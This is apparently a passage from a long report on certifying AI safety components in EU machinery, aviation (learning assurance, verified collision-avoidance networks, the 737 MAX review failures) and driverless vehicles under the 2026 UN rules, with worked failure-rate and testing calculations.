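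Module H requires a company to report planned changes to its quality system, but not to get a separate certificate for each new model. The company could retrain its network and ship the new version before anyone at the notified body had run it. This suits a maker that updates often, but it gives a buyer the least direct evidence about any particular network, because a team can follow every procedure and still train a model that fails to detect grey gloves.

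Unit verification, or module G, covers one product and no further copies of it. The notified body examines and tests the unit, issues a certificate for the tests, and puts its identification number on the unit or has the manufacturer do so. The manufacturer declares that the unit conforms and may sell it or put it into service. The procedure suits a one-off production line with a built-in AI system, where type-examination would bring no savings.

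### What the notified body has to judge

EU law states its requirements for control systems in absolute terms. Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and protective devices must "remain fully effective or give a stop command". A camera that overlooks a hand fails the second requirement. Taken literally, these requirements would exclude every neural network and probably much conventional equipment.

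A general clause relaxes the requirements where the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet an objective in full. The design must then come as close to the objective as possible. The Regulation sets no maximum failure probability, so the notified body has to judge whether failing to detect one hand in 1,000 is close enough, or one in 10,000. Where no standard provides a solution, the notified body checks during type-examination whether the manufacturer's own solutions satisfy the law, and during unit verification it chooses the tests.

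Two competent bodies could therefore ask for very different amounts of evidence, and the manufacturer chooses which one to approach. The law requires the manufacturer to state in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another body, and notified bodies must tell one another about certificates they refuse. These rules make it harder to try a second body after a refusal, but they do not stop a manufacturer from going to the most lenient body first.

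Other requirements are easier to check. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must be able to record data on its safety decisions, and this data must be kept for a year. A log of safety software versions must remain available for five years after each upload. An inspector can at least use the log to find out which version of the network was running on the day of an accident.

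### The CE mark and the certificate

The manufacturer affixes the CE mark to a product to claim that it meets EU requirements. People often mistake the mark for a safety certificate from an official laboratory. A notified body's certificate is a separate document, and most machinery does not have one.

If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the CE mark. A buyer can't tell from the number whether the body tested the product or audited the company's procedures, but the EU declaration of conformity, which the manufacturer signs, names both the body and the procedure. For a type-examination, it also refers to the certificate.

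Once the camera has its declaration and CE mark, importers and distributors may sell it. They must check that the mark, declaration and instructions are there, but they don't repeat the tests. A company that builds the camera into a new press then has to assess the press. Hand-fed metal presses are also a Part B product if the moving parts can travel more than 6 millimetres at more than 30 millimetres a second. The finished press therefore needs its own declaration and CE mark, and the camera's certificate is one item in the press's file.

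A factory that fits the camera to an old press takes on a manufacturer's duties if the change is a "substantial modification". This is a change that the press maker did not plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that calls for further protection, such as a new protective device that requires alterations to the safety control system. If removing the light curtain makes the change substantial, the factory must assess the modified press and declare on its own responsibility that the press conforms. Otherwise the factory remains a user, subject to national rules on worker protection, and the plant manager decides whether to switch the camera on.

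Authorities can also intervene after a product is sold. If they find it breaks the rules, they can demand corrections and, if these fail, have it withdrawn or recalled. A member state must act even against a product that meets every requirement if it still presents a risk to people.

### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

When Locherer and colleagues described the approval of AI safety components, a notified body also had to examine the component under the AI Act after the machinery assessment. This examination could involve access to the training data and the model, and retraining if the evidence was inadequate. The manufacturer then issued a single declaration covering both laws.

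*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed this stage. It moved machinery from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, where the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply directly, to Section B, where they apply through each sector's own legislation. Little of the AI Act now applies directly to high-risk AI in machinery beyond the rule that classifies a system as high-risk, a provision on testing in real conditions, and some closing articles.

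The duties are due to return through the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add safety requirements to it that reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on risk management, data, quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. It will do so by delegated act, a form of legislation that it adopts itself but that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block.

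| Date | What changes for AI in machinery |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus takes effect and machinery moves to Section B |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies, including compulsory outside assessment under points 5 and 6 |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for the new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation to apply |

The better-known date of 2 December 2027 concerns a different group of high-risk systems, such as those for biometric identification.

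For about 18 months, notified bodies will assess AI safety components under a law with few requirements specific to AI. In the meantime, the European Union allows manufacturers to use harmonised standards written for the AI Act, and authorities will presume that products following those standards meet the machinery law's requirements for high-risk AI. This may not help much at first, because late standards were one reason for postponing the AI Act's deadlines.

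*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, describes the aim as reorganising the obligations, not eliminating them. It adds that the effect will depend on the content of the delegated acts. Manufacturers benefit because one assessment replaces two overlapping ones. Workers lose no protection if the Commission carries over the requirements in full and on time, but they lose a good deal if it weakens them to simplify the rules.

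The argument over frozen models also affects whether the AI Act's 2028 requirements apply. The Act classes a safety component as high-risk only if the product needs third-party assessment. If the undefined phrase in point 5 excludes frozen models, the crane monitor would not need that assessment, and the 2028 requirements, including the rules on training data, would probably not apply to it either.

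### Standards, assessors and the first certificates

The Commission intends to carry over the vast majority of the harmonised standards that support the old directive, according to *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)*, a report by the construction equipment manufacturers' association CECE. As of April 2026, the Commission had not yet adopted its first formal decision to list standards under the new Regulation. Carrying over the old standards will help makers of light curtains and interlocked gates, but not makers of neural networks. In August, EUROGIP wrote that harmonised standards on AI were not yet available under the Regulation.

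The guidance on AI in machinery is so far mostly advisory. IBF Solutions lists a 2021 technical report from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) on what machine learning means for machinery safety. The report's contents also appear in the draft of a new edition of EN ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing machinery risks. The draft deals with unintended self-developing behaviour. The 2024 ISO/IEC technical report covers functional safety, and its fuller successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still partly in draft in spring 2026.

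Publishing TS 22440 would give manufacturers and notified bodies a common method but would not by itself create a legal presumption of conformity. A European standards organisation would have to adopt a suitable standard, and the Commission would have to list it. The Commission can also write common specifications with the same legal effect, but only after it has requested a standard and the request has failed.

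A national authority must check that a notified body is competent before notifying it for particular procedures and product categories, so a body that may examine vehicle lifts cannot automatically examine neural networks. The Commission and other member states then have between two weeks and two months to object. Locherer and colleagues mention a possible shortage of bodies for AI safety components but give no figures. The Digital Omnibus may ease any shortage slightly, since a body that examines AI in machinery no longer needs a separate designation under the AI Act for that work.

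A shortage of assessment methods may be a bigger obstacle than having too few notified bodies. Assessors have established procedures for conventional software, but Locherer and colleagues found no concrete, systematic approach to AI that notified bodies accept. However, the first standards to cover both AI and safety do call for a safety case.

No AI safety component appears to have a published certificate under points 5 and 6 yet. When suppliers start to advertise certified AI, buyers will need to check what the certificate covers. It might cover only the supplier's quality system or the conventional electronics around the network, which would not show that anyone outside the company had tested how often the network fails to detect a hand.

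### When missed detections break the safety argument

Locherer and colleagues propose that once a certified person detector is in use, engineers treat about five missed detections in a row as a sign that the safety argument no longer holds. Such a run is more informative than the average detection rate.

Suppose that, according to the safety case, the network misses a person in one frame in 1,000 and misses in different frames are unrelated. The chance of missing five given frames in a row is then one in a million billion. With a person in view for eight hours a day at 30 frames a second, such a run would occur about once every three million years. If one occurs in the first month, the claim is almost certainly false.

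A second network could also detect people in 99.9% of frames, but with its misses clustered, so that after one miss it has a 90% chance of missing the next frame too. It would fail to detect the person about 86 separate times a day, and about 57 of those gaps would last five frames or longer. An engineer who watches only the detection rate cannot tell the two networks apart, but counting runs of misses would identify the second one on the first day.

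Clustering is the more realistic case, because neighbouring frames are so alike. The threshold also has to fit the machine. The safety distance at the press allows 0.1 seconds for the camera and network to react. At 30 frames a second, three missed frames double the reaction time, so engineers there would need an indicator that responds to shorter gaps.

Once engineers have found the cause, which could be dirt on the lens, new overalls or a worker crouching to pick something up, they may have to update the system. A manufacturer that has reason to believe its product breaks EU rules must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it, and must inform the authorities if it endangers people.

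That duty depends on the manufacturer learning of the camera's misses, which happen in the factory. The Machinery Regulation does not oblige a factory that only uses the camera to report them. The AI requirements due by August 2028 should narrow this gap, because they must include monitoring after sale. Until then, a careful manufacturer would use its sales contracts to require factories to report misses.

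If the remedy is to retrain the network, the certification route determines how soon the new version can be installed on the press. A maker with a type-examination certificate has to wait for the notified body to approve it, and until then workers rely on the old version or on another guard. A maker with an approved quality system can release the new version as soon as it has completed its own tests.

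## Machine learning on aircraft

Civil aviation authorities publish numerical limits on how often aircraft systems may fail, and the limits get stricter as the possible harm increases. An engineer who wants to put a neural network on an aircraft therefore starts with a target, whereas under EU machinery law a notified body has to judge for itself how often a camera may fail to detect a hand. But aviation's methods for meeting such targets assume that people can fully specify the equipment.

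### Who approves an aircraft

The company that designs an aircraft applies for a type certificate, aviation's form of type approval, and must show that the design complies with the airworthiness rules. An authority such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) or the American Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) examines the evidence and decides whether the design complies. EASA also publishes methods of compliance that it accepts, and industry bodies write technical standards that support them (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025, *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*).

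Airlines need their own approvals. Each aircraft must have a certificate of airworthiness, and the airline must hold an operator's certificate. Inspectors examine the airline's crew training, maintenance and procedures for the operator's certificate. Some operations, such as landing in thick fog, require separate permission. Within these limits, the airline decides what to fly, and a captain can refuse an aircraft on the day of a flight.

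New equipment may also need new operating rules. Industry bodies published a standard for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xa in 2018, but according to EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)*, the agency did not propose rules for introducing it into European airspace until May 2023.

### From a tolerated failure rate to a learned component

Designers of large aircraft classify each possible failure by its worst credible effect. For each class, the authorities' guidance sets a tolerated frequency and a development assurance level, which determines how rigorously engineers must work.

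| Severity | Typical effect | Tolerated frequency, per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or discomfort | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

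No single failure is allowed to have a catastrophic effect, however unlikely that failure is. Engineers cannot test a complete system for a billion hours, so they draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of smaller failures that would cause a catastrophic one. They then give each part a share of the total failure rate permitted.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that aviation's standards for conventional software deliberately avoid failure probabilities and rely on a rigorous process to find and correct errors. This approach doesn't work for a neural network, because even a well-made one will give wrong answers for some inputs. Pai therefore expects authorities to require both an assurance level and a numerical target for learned components, and works through an example at NASA's Ames Research Center.

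The example is an emergency braking system for aircraft on the ground. A forward-facing camera films the taxiway, and when a neural network detects a "No Entry" sign, the system warns the pilots. The system could also brake automatically, but Pai considers only the warning. A missing warning counts as minor because the pilots are also looking for the signs, so it is allowed to occur once in 1,000 flight hours. With an average flight of four hours, that is four times in 1,000 flights.

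Pai's fault tree, adapted from a 2024 study by Dmitriev and colleagues, assigns a tenth of this, or 4 in 10,000 flights, to signs that the network misses. An aircraft passes two such signs on an average flight, so Pai halves the figure, which means the network may miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations.

The next step is to turn this into a requirement for single images. An aircraft taxiing at the maximum of 30 knots covers about 15 metres a second. It travels 46 metres while the pilot reacts, which takes 3 seconds, and another 20 while braking. If detection starts 85 metres from the sign, the greatest distance the design requires, about 19 metres remain, or 1.2 seconds. The design allows 12 images for detection, and a simple rule confirms the sign if the network found it in at least 6 of them. The system then fails only if the network misses the sign in 7 or more images.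 If it misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of that is:

P(failure) = the sum, for i from 7 to 12, of C(12, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(12 − i)

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The failure probability stays within the limit of 2 in 10,000 as long as p is no more than about 12.4%. Pai requires the network to miss a sign in no more than 10% of images, which gives a failure probability of about 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the limit. Dmitriev and colleagues had used a different formula, accepting a miss rate of up to 19% and requiring 5 detections to confirm a sign. By the formula above, those values would produce about 4 failures in 10,000, twice the limit.

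The calculation depends heavily on the images being independent, and 12 images taken within about a second are far from independent. Suppose one sign in ten has faded so badly that the network never detects it, and the network detects all the others in every image. Its miss rate per image is 10%, exactly as required, but the system misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. Pai concedes that successive images are not independent and argues that engineers may use the assumption to set the requirements but not to verify them. This only partly answers the problem, because a network can meet the requirement for single images while the system fails to meet its own requirement, as in the example of the faded signs.

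Someone therefore has to test the system's limit directly, with sequences of images from real approaches. For 95% confidence, the zero-failure formula requires about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign. Pai's estimate of 26,393 test samples is instead for measuring the miss rate per image. That many independent samples are enough to show, with 99.9% confidence, that the rate in the test is within 1.2 percentage points of the true rate.

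Pai assumes a clean, working camera and leaves out false alarms, and says this makes the requirements too optimistic. Rating a missed sign as "minor" affects the requirements even more. If no pilot were watching for signs, an authority might well rate a miss as hazardous. Dividing the permitted total the same way would then give a limit of 2 in 100 million, and supporting that limit would take about 150 million approaches without a miss.

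### Proofs about collision-avoidance networks

A mathematical proof might show that a system meets a target when testing can't. The best-studied example in aviation is ACAS X, a family of systems that advise how to avoid another aircraft. Its designers calculated in advance how good each piece of advice would be in a very large number of situations and stored the scores in tables. Werner and colleagues note that the tables are hard to fit on certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the tables of ACAS Xu, the version for drones. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that this cut the memory needed from over 2 gigabytes to less than 3 megabytes.

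This is an unusually favourable use of machine learning because the tables list the correct outputs, whereas no such table exists for recognising hands or signs. Engineers can check the network's outputs against every entry, but they also need to know what the network does between entries.

*Reluplex* describes a program that can answer some of these questions for every input in a given range. Each of the 45 prototype networks contains 300 artificial neurons, and each neuron outputs either zero or its input unchanged. Once it is clear which neurons output zero, the rest is a set of linear equations that a computer can solve. The 2^300 combinations of zero and non-zero neurons are too many to try one by one, so the program rules out large groups of them at once and examines cases separately only when it has to. Unless it runs out of time, it either proves that no input in the range breaks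 a rule or produces an input that does.

Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They also found inputs for which one network broke a different rule. If two aircraft are far apart in height and the last advice was a weak left turn, the network should either repeat that advice or report "clear of conflict". Ordinary testing could easily have missed these inputs, since they are a tiny fraction of all possible inputs.

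A proof covers only the property as specified. In the head-on case, "straight ahead and approaching" means that the aircraft are between 1,500 and 1,800 feet apart and each is flying at 960 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second. The proof shows that the network raises an alert in that situation, but not that the alert comes early enough to help.

Researchers have to model the flight as well as the network to find out whether aircraft that follow the network's advice stay apart. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) combined bounds on the network's outputs with a calculation of everywhere the two aircraft could go. They proved that some networks modelled on ACAS X prevent collisions if both aircraft manoeuvre within set limits. When they relaxed those limits, they found potentially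 unsafe encounters. Their method can account for sensor errors and slow pilot responses, but someone still has to decide how much error and delay to allow for.

The tables can also be wrong. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked out which advice is safe under an idealised model of flight and found cases in which an ACAS X table of the time advised something else. A network that copied that table perfectly would give the same advice in those cases. A smaller worry is that the proof program and the aircraft's computer may round numbers differently, so a result with a very thin margin may not hold on the aircraft.

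Even correct advice helps only if pilots follow it. In 2002, as two aircraft approached each other over Überlingen in southern Germany, an older collision-avoidance system correctly told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The first crew instead obeyed an air traffic controller who had told them to descend. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

In an arrangement called Safety Net, engineers can use the network only in situations where they have shown that it agrees with the original table, and keep the table entries for the rest. According to Werner and colleagues, this still saves memory while keeping the compressed data correct. Safety Net resembles the guards that Adelard recommends for nuclear plants, except that the table entries supply the right answer instead of only limiting the damage from a wrong one.

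### European and American rules

The EU's AI Act has always worked through aviation's own legislation, as it has for machinery since July 2026. EASA therefore has to write the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into aviation rules. On 10 November 2025 it published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the proposal contains general standards on assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not responded to them.

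These general standards do not yet specify what an aircraft maker or an airport has to do. A second proposal is meant to connect them to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's terms of reference for this work include regulations on air crews, air traffic controllers and aerodromes, among others. The agency planned to publish the second proposal in 2026, according to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025). It had not done so as of 10 September.

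Meanwhile, companies can use EASA's guidance, which sorts AI by how much people remain involved. At level 1 the AI assists a person. At level 2 it takes some decisions or actions under human oversight, and at level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention. The 2024 edition covers levels 1 and 2. EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed, but may apply it to individual projects through a document called a certification review item. On 3 June 2026 EASA (2026) released a draft of the next edition, which adds level 3 and techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Comments closed on 12 August.

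EASA's central idea is "learning assurance", which extends the traditional emphasis on process to the choice of data and the training. Some older checks are no longer meaningful for neural networks. Testers of conventional software keep testing until they have run every part of the program. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can score 100% on this measure. EASA asks instead for evidence about the data, performance on separate test data, and a quantified limit on how much worse the network may do on new inputs. At first it will not accept learned components at assurance levels A or B, the levels for failures that could kill people on board.

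The FAA has started from individual products. Under its roadmap, the first approvals are reserved for "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, as opposed to "learning" AI, which keeps changing. The EU's Machinery Regulation leaves this distinction unclear. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the FAA's work with Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, on a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. Pilots can ignore the recommendation, so the function is at level D. Collins submitted a description of the network, its training data and its test results, and agreed with the FAA on what evidence would show compliance. The agreement is not an approval to install the network on a particular aircraft.

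Both authorities are waiting for a common industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected it in mid-2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European working group's page, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 and a group meeting on 7 December. Supporting reports, including one on use cases, are due in June 2027. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the group has not agreed on a method for higher levels.

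The FAA also objects that the draft focuses too much on how developers work and too little on evaluating the finished network. It wants measurements of the deployed model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. The objection is sound, since a careful process can still produce a network that misses faded signs. But measurements have the same limits as any other test, and an authority can't interpret the results without knowing where the test data came from. British nuclear inspectors ask for evidence about both the development process and the finished system, and aviation will probably need both too.

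### When a tool needs its own approval

Engineers also use AI to design aircraft and to prepare the evidence for certification. Xcert AI, one of ten finalists in an EASA competition in September 2026, helps them work through compliance requirements. A mistake made by such a tool could end up in an aircraft that contains no AI.

In aviation, qualifying a tool means showing that it is dependable enough for its intended use. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. It added that if people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check, they should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

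When a language model writes part of a flight-control program and engineers review and test that code as thoroughly as they would a colleague's, they don't need to know how often the model makes mistakes, because they have examined the result. But if an airline uses a neural network to look for corrosion in inspection photographs, and nobody else looks at the pictures it clears, the airline is relying on the network itself and has to show how much corrosion the network misses.

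Under EASA's guidance, a developer who claims that the training process reliably produces a safe model has to qualify the training software. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA prefers developers to rely on that software as little as possible and to verify the finished model.

The principle is easiest to apply where checking a result is simpler than producing it. For example, an AI might search for a proof about a collision-avoidance network while a small conventional program checks each step. Then only the checking program needs qualification, although people still have to decide whether the proven statement is the one that matters.

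A hazard analysis is much harder to verify fully because a hazard may be missing from the list, as with the press. To find a missing hazard, someone has to redo much of the analysis without looking at the tool's answer, which cancels most of the effort the tool saved. Companies will be tempted to call a quick read-through full verification, so an authority that applies EASA's principle should ask what the reviewer did to find omissions.

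### The Boeing 737 MAX

The low ratings of the taxiway warning and the altitude adviser depend on pilots noticing errors and dealing with them. EASA's conference paper warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". Boeing's 737 MAX showed what can happen when reviewers accept a wrong assumption about pilots. The automatic function involved, MCAS, contained no AI. It followed a fixed rule, pushing the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high.

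The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea after a faulty sensor repeatedly activated MCAS. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in the same way on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people, and authorities around the world grounded the 737 MAX.

Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as major, two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. That rating allowed the design to rely on a single sensor, which the rule against single failures would have prohibited if Boeing had rated the failure as catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the movement of the tail but not the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off in the cockpit. Real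 crews had to work out what was wrong while dealing with several warnings at once.

Boeing had evidence against its assumption. According to the 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, federal guidance was based on pilots responding within four seconds, but one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA. During development, it had also increased the furthest MCAS could move the tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training pilots need.

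The FAA had authorised a unit of Boeing employees to check compliance on its behalf, and this unit did much of the review. Many of its members were technically independent, but they worked for the same company as the designers, and Boeing wanted the aircraft finished on time and without expensive new pilot training. FAA engineers who had not seen the simulator result and did not fully understand the stronger version of MCAS had little reason to question the rating.

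In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA may no longer delegate findings of compliance for critical features of an airliner's design until it has itself reviewed and validated the design's assumptions about human behaviour. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any function that can operate flight controls without a command from the crew. The FAA approves the individual employees who act on its behalf, and the Act forbids managers from interfering with their work.

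Congress left delegation itself in place, and there is a good case for it. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then head of the FAA, told a Senate hearing that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. Delegation also uses inside knowledge that outside assessors lack. In January 2020 an expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded that delegation was effective and should continue. Airliners became extremely safe during decades when manufacturers' employees did much of the checking.

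That record is strong evidence for delegating routine work, such as confirming that a part withstands a given load. It is weaker evidence for delegating the assessment of a novel function whose danger depends on how people will react, because familiar methods are missing and the manufacturer has most to lose from an unfavorable finding. The 2020 law sensibly leaves the FAA to judge assumptions about how people will react, but the agency still needs staff who know enough to challenge them. The FAA can also take delegated work back. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft, and it did not return any of that work until September 2025, when Boeing and the FAA began issuing the certificates in alternate weeks.

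## Driverless vehicles: the 2026 UN rules and the Cruise suspension

A new airliner design needs an authority's approval before anyone can sell the aircraft, but countries differ on whether new car models do too. In the European Union, Britain and Japan, an authority examines each new model and grants type approval before the first sale. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards and then sell them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) intervenes later if it finds a defect.

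The American standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but not driving software. A company can add such software to a car with an ordinary steering wheel and pedals and put the car on the road without federal permission. Individual states such as California therefore decide whether to allow it.

### One set of rules under two treaties

On 24 June 2026, governments meeting under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global rules for vehicles that do all the driving while their automated system is on. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that they voted on the same rules twice, once for each of two treaties with different member countries.

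The first vote, under a 1958 agreement, produced UN Regulation No. 185. Countries in this agreement recognise one another's type approvals, so a car approved in one can be sold in the others without further checks. The second vote, under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada, produced Global Technical Regulation No. 26. It does not require countries to recognise one another's approvals, and each country can apply it through type approval or the manufacturer's own certification. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country that finds it cannot adopt the rules must give its reasons in writing.

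Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. A formal notice dated 30 July gave the treaty's members six months to object (United Nations, 2026). Objections from more than a fifth of the 62 members, which means at least 13, would block the Regulation. Otherwise it takes effect at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected it to take effect about a month after the vote (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*). No manufacturer can hold an approval under the Regulation yet, though a UNECE official told the news agency AFP that a few were "already in the starting blocks" (carried by CTV News).

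The Global Technical Regulation already exists, but it binds no manufacturer until a country writes it into national law. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the American law firm Sidley, concludes that the United States will almost certainly not do so. Federal law requires American vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and the UN rules mostly aren't. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and taking comments until July 2027.

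Some driverless vehicles can already get type approval in Europe. A 2022 EU regulation allows Germany's motor transport authority, the KBA, to approve them for production in small series, according to the KBA's *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function*.

Mutual recognition saves manufacturers from repeating the same examination in dozens of countries, but it also means that one lenient authority can open all those markets to a car. At a meeting in January 2026, Switzerland asked whether certain powers in the draft would also belong to authorities in countries that receive an approved car. Britain's delegate answered that only the authority granting the approval would have them, according to *ADS* (2026), from the vehicle regulation database GlobalAutoRegs. The approval covers only the vehicle, so a company that wants to run a taxi service with it still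 needs whatever permission local law requires.

### What a manufacturer has to supply

Under both sets of rules, the manufacturer needs a safety management system, meaning the procedures and responsibilities it uses to control risk from the first design until the last vehicle is retired. Independent internal auditors and outside auditors check this system periodically. Where type approval applies, the outside audit comes before vehicle approval. The KBA, for example, requires a certificate for the management system before it will consider a vehicle under the EU's existing rules. An authority can delegate the examination to a technical service, a private company it has designated for this work. *German Federal Motor Authority (KBA) turns to TÜV SÜD* (James, 2023) reports that the KBA gave TÜV SÜD this role for management systems and safety concepts in 2023.

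The manufacturer also writes a safety case for the driving system, which has to describe the operating domain, including road types, speed limits, weather and light. Its broad claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The rules set no maximum crash rate. One requirement is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", where ADS stands for automated driving system. As with the press camera, the assessor has to judge how close the system must come to meeting this requirement.

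The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Simulation can cover millions of miles overnight, but its results are reliable only if it models pedestrians, rain and sensors accurately. The manufacturer therefore has to show that its simulator is credible and state the conditions in which it is not. The authority decides whether the test methods are suitable and can ask for demonstrations or further tests.

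If the assessor's own tests appear to show a violation, the manufacturer first repeats them, under a procedure described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), which was still a proposal in the summer of 2026. If the manufacturer gets the same result, it has to develop a remedy and prove that it works; otherwise, the two sides discuss the discrepancy and agree what to do next. This protects manufacturers from faulty tests, but a system that fails only sometimes could easily pass the repetition. For example, a car that mishandles a manoeuvre one time in five has an 80% chance of passing a single repeat.

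Once the vehicles are in use, the manufacturer monitors them and reports serious occurrences to the authority. Each vehicle must also record safety-relevant data and protect it against tampering. Because serious crashes are rare, the European Commission has looked for measurements that give earlier warning. It tested two of them on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The better one, the distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. However, the data came from human drivers, and a driverless car might keep a safe distance but crash for some other reason.

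Much of this is still unsettled. In September 2026 Britain submitted a list of mismatches in the new text, including requirements that the text does not provide a way to assess. Japan has asked how to treat systems in which a single AI model does everything from detecting the road to choosing a course, since investigators may be unable to find the cause of a crash. The Netherlands has proposed approving a company's procedures for managing AI, which would avoid a new approval each time the model changes. This would let a retrained network reach the public before anyone outside the company had tested it, as the EU's full quality assurance procedure for machinery does.

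In March 2027, governments may adopt the guidance on how to apply the rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). Regulation No. 185 is due to take effect about two months earlier, so the first applicants may face authorities that have not yet agreed how to interpret it.

### Vehicle, operator and taxi permit in Britain

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle first needs approval as a vehicle. The transport secretary can then separately authorise it as self-driving, for stated places and circumstances, if it can drive safely and legally without a human watching the road. The authorisation names a company, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, that is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The company must be of good repute and financially sound.

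If nobody on board is responsible for the vehicle, a separately licensed operator must oversee the journey. A company can also apply for a permit to carry passengers, and the local taxi licensing authority must consent if the service resembles a taxi. The Act thus gives a city some say over whether robotaxis operate on its streets but does not require it to assess the software.

Separate licences for developers and operators make sense because a safe car can have a poor operator. If a driverless car stops across the entrance to a fire station, the developer may be at fault for the stop, but the operator is at fault if the car is still there twenty minutes later. Responsibility is harder to divide when control-room staff help a car with a situation it cannot handle alone. Britain has suggested that the UN experts distinguish remote assistance, in which a person supplies information and the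 car keeps driving itself, from remote driving, in which the person takes over.

The Act became law in May 2024, but most of the scheme depends on further regulations. The government plans to have the whole scheme, including authorisation and operator licensing, working in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it brought forward the passenger permits so that companies could start small pilot services from spring 2026.

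The Act also requires ministers to write safety principles, which must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Like the UN rules, it sets no numerical safety standard.

### 275 million miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the zero-failure formula, a driverless fleet has to cover about 3 divided by that rate, or 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no worse. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

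| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 2 months |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 1 month |

Even a system that caused half as many deaths as human drivers would probably fail the first test, because it would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles, and with two, to 580 million. Kalra and Paddock found that the 100 cars would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing that a system is 20% safer than human drivers if it really is.

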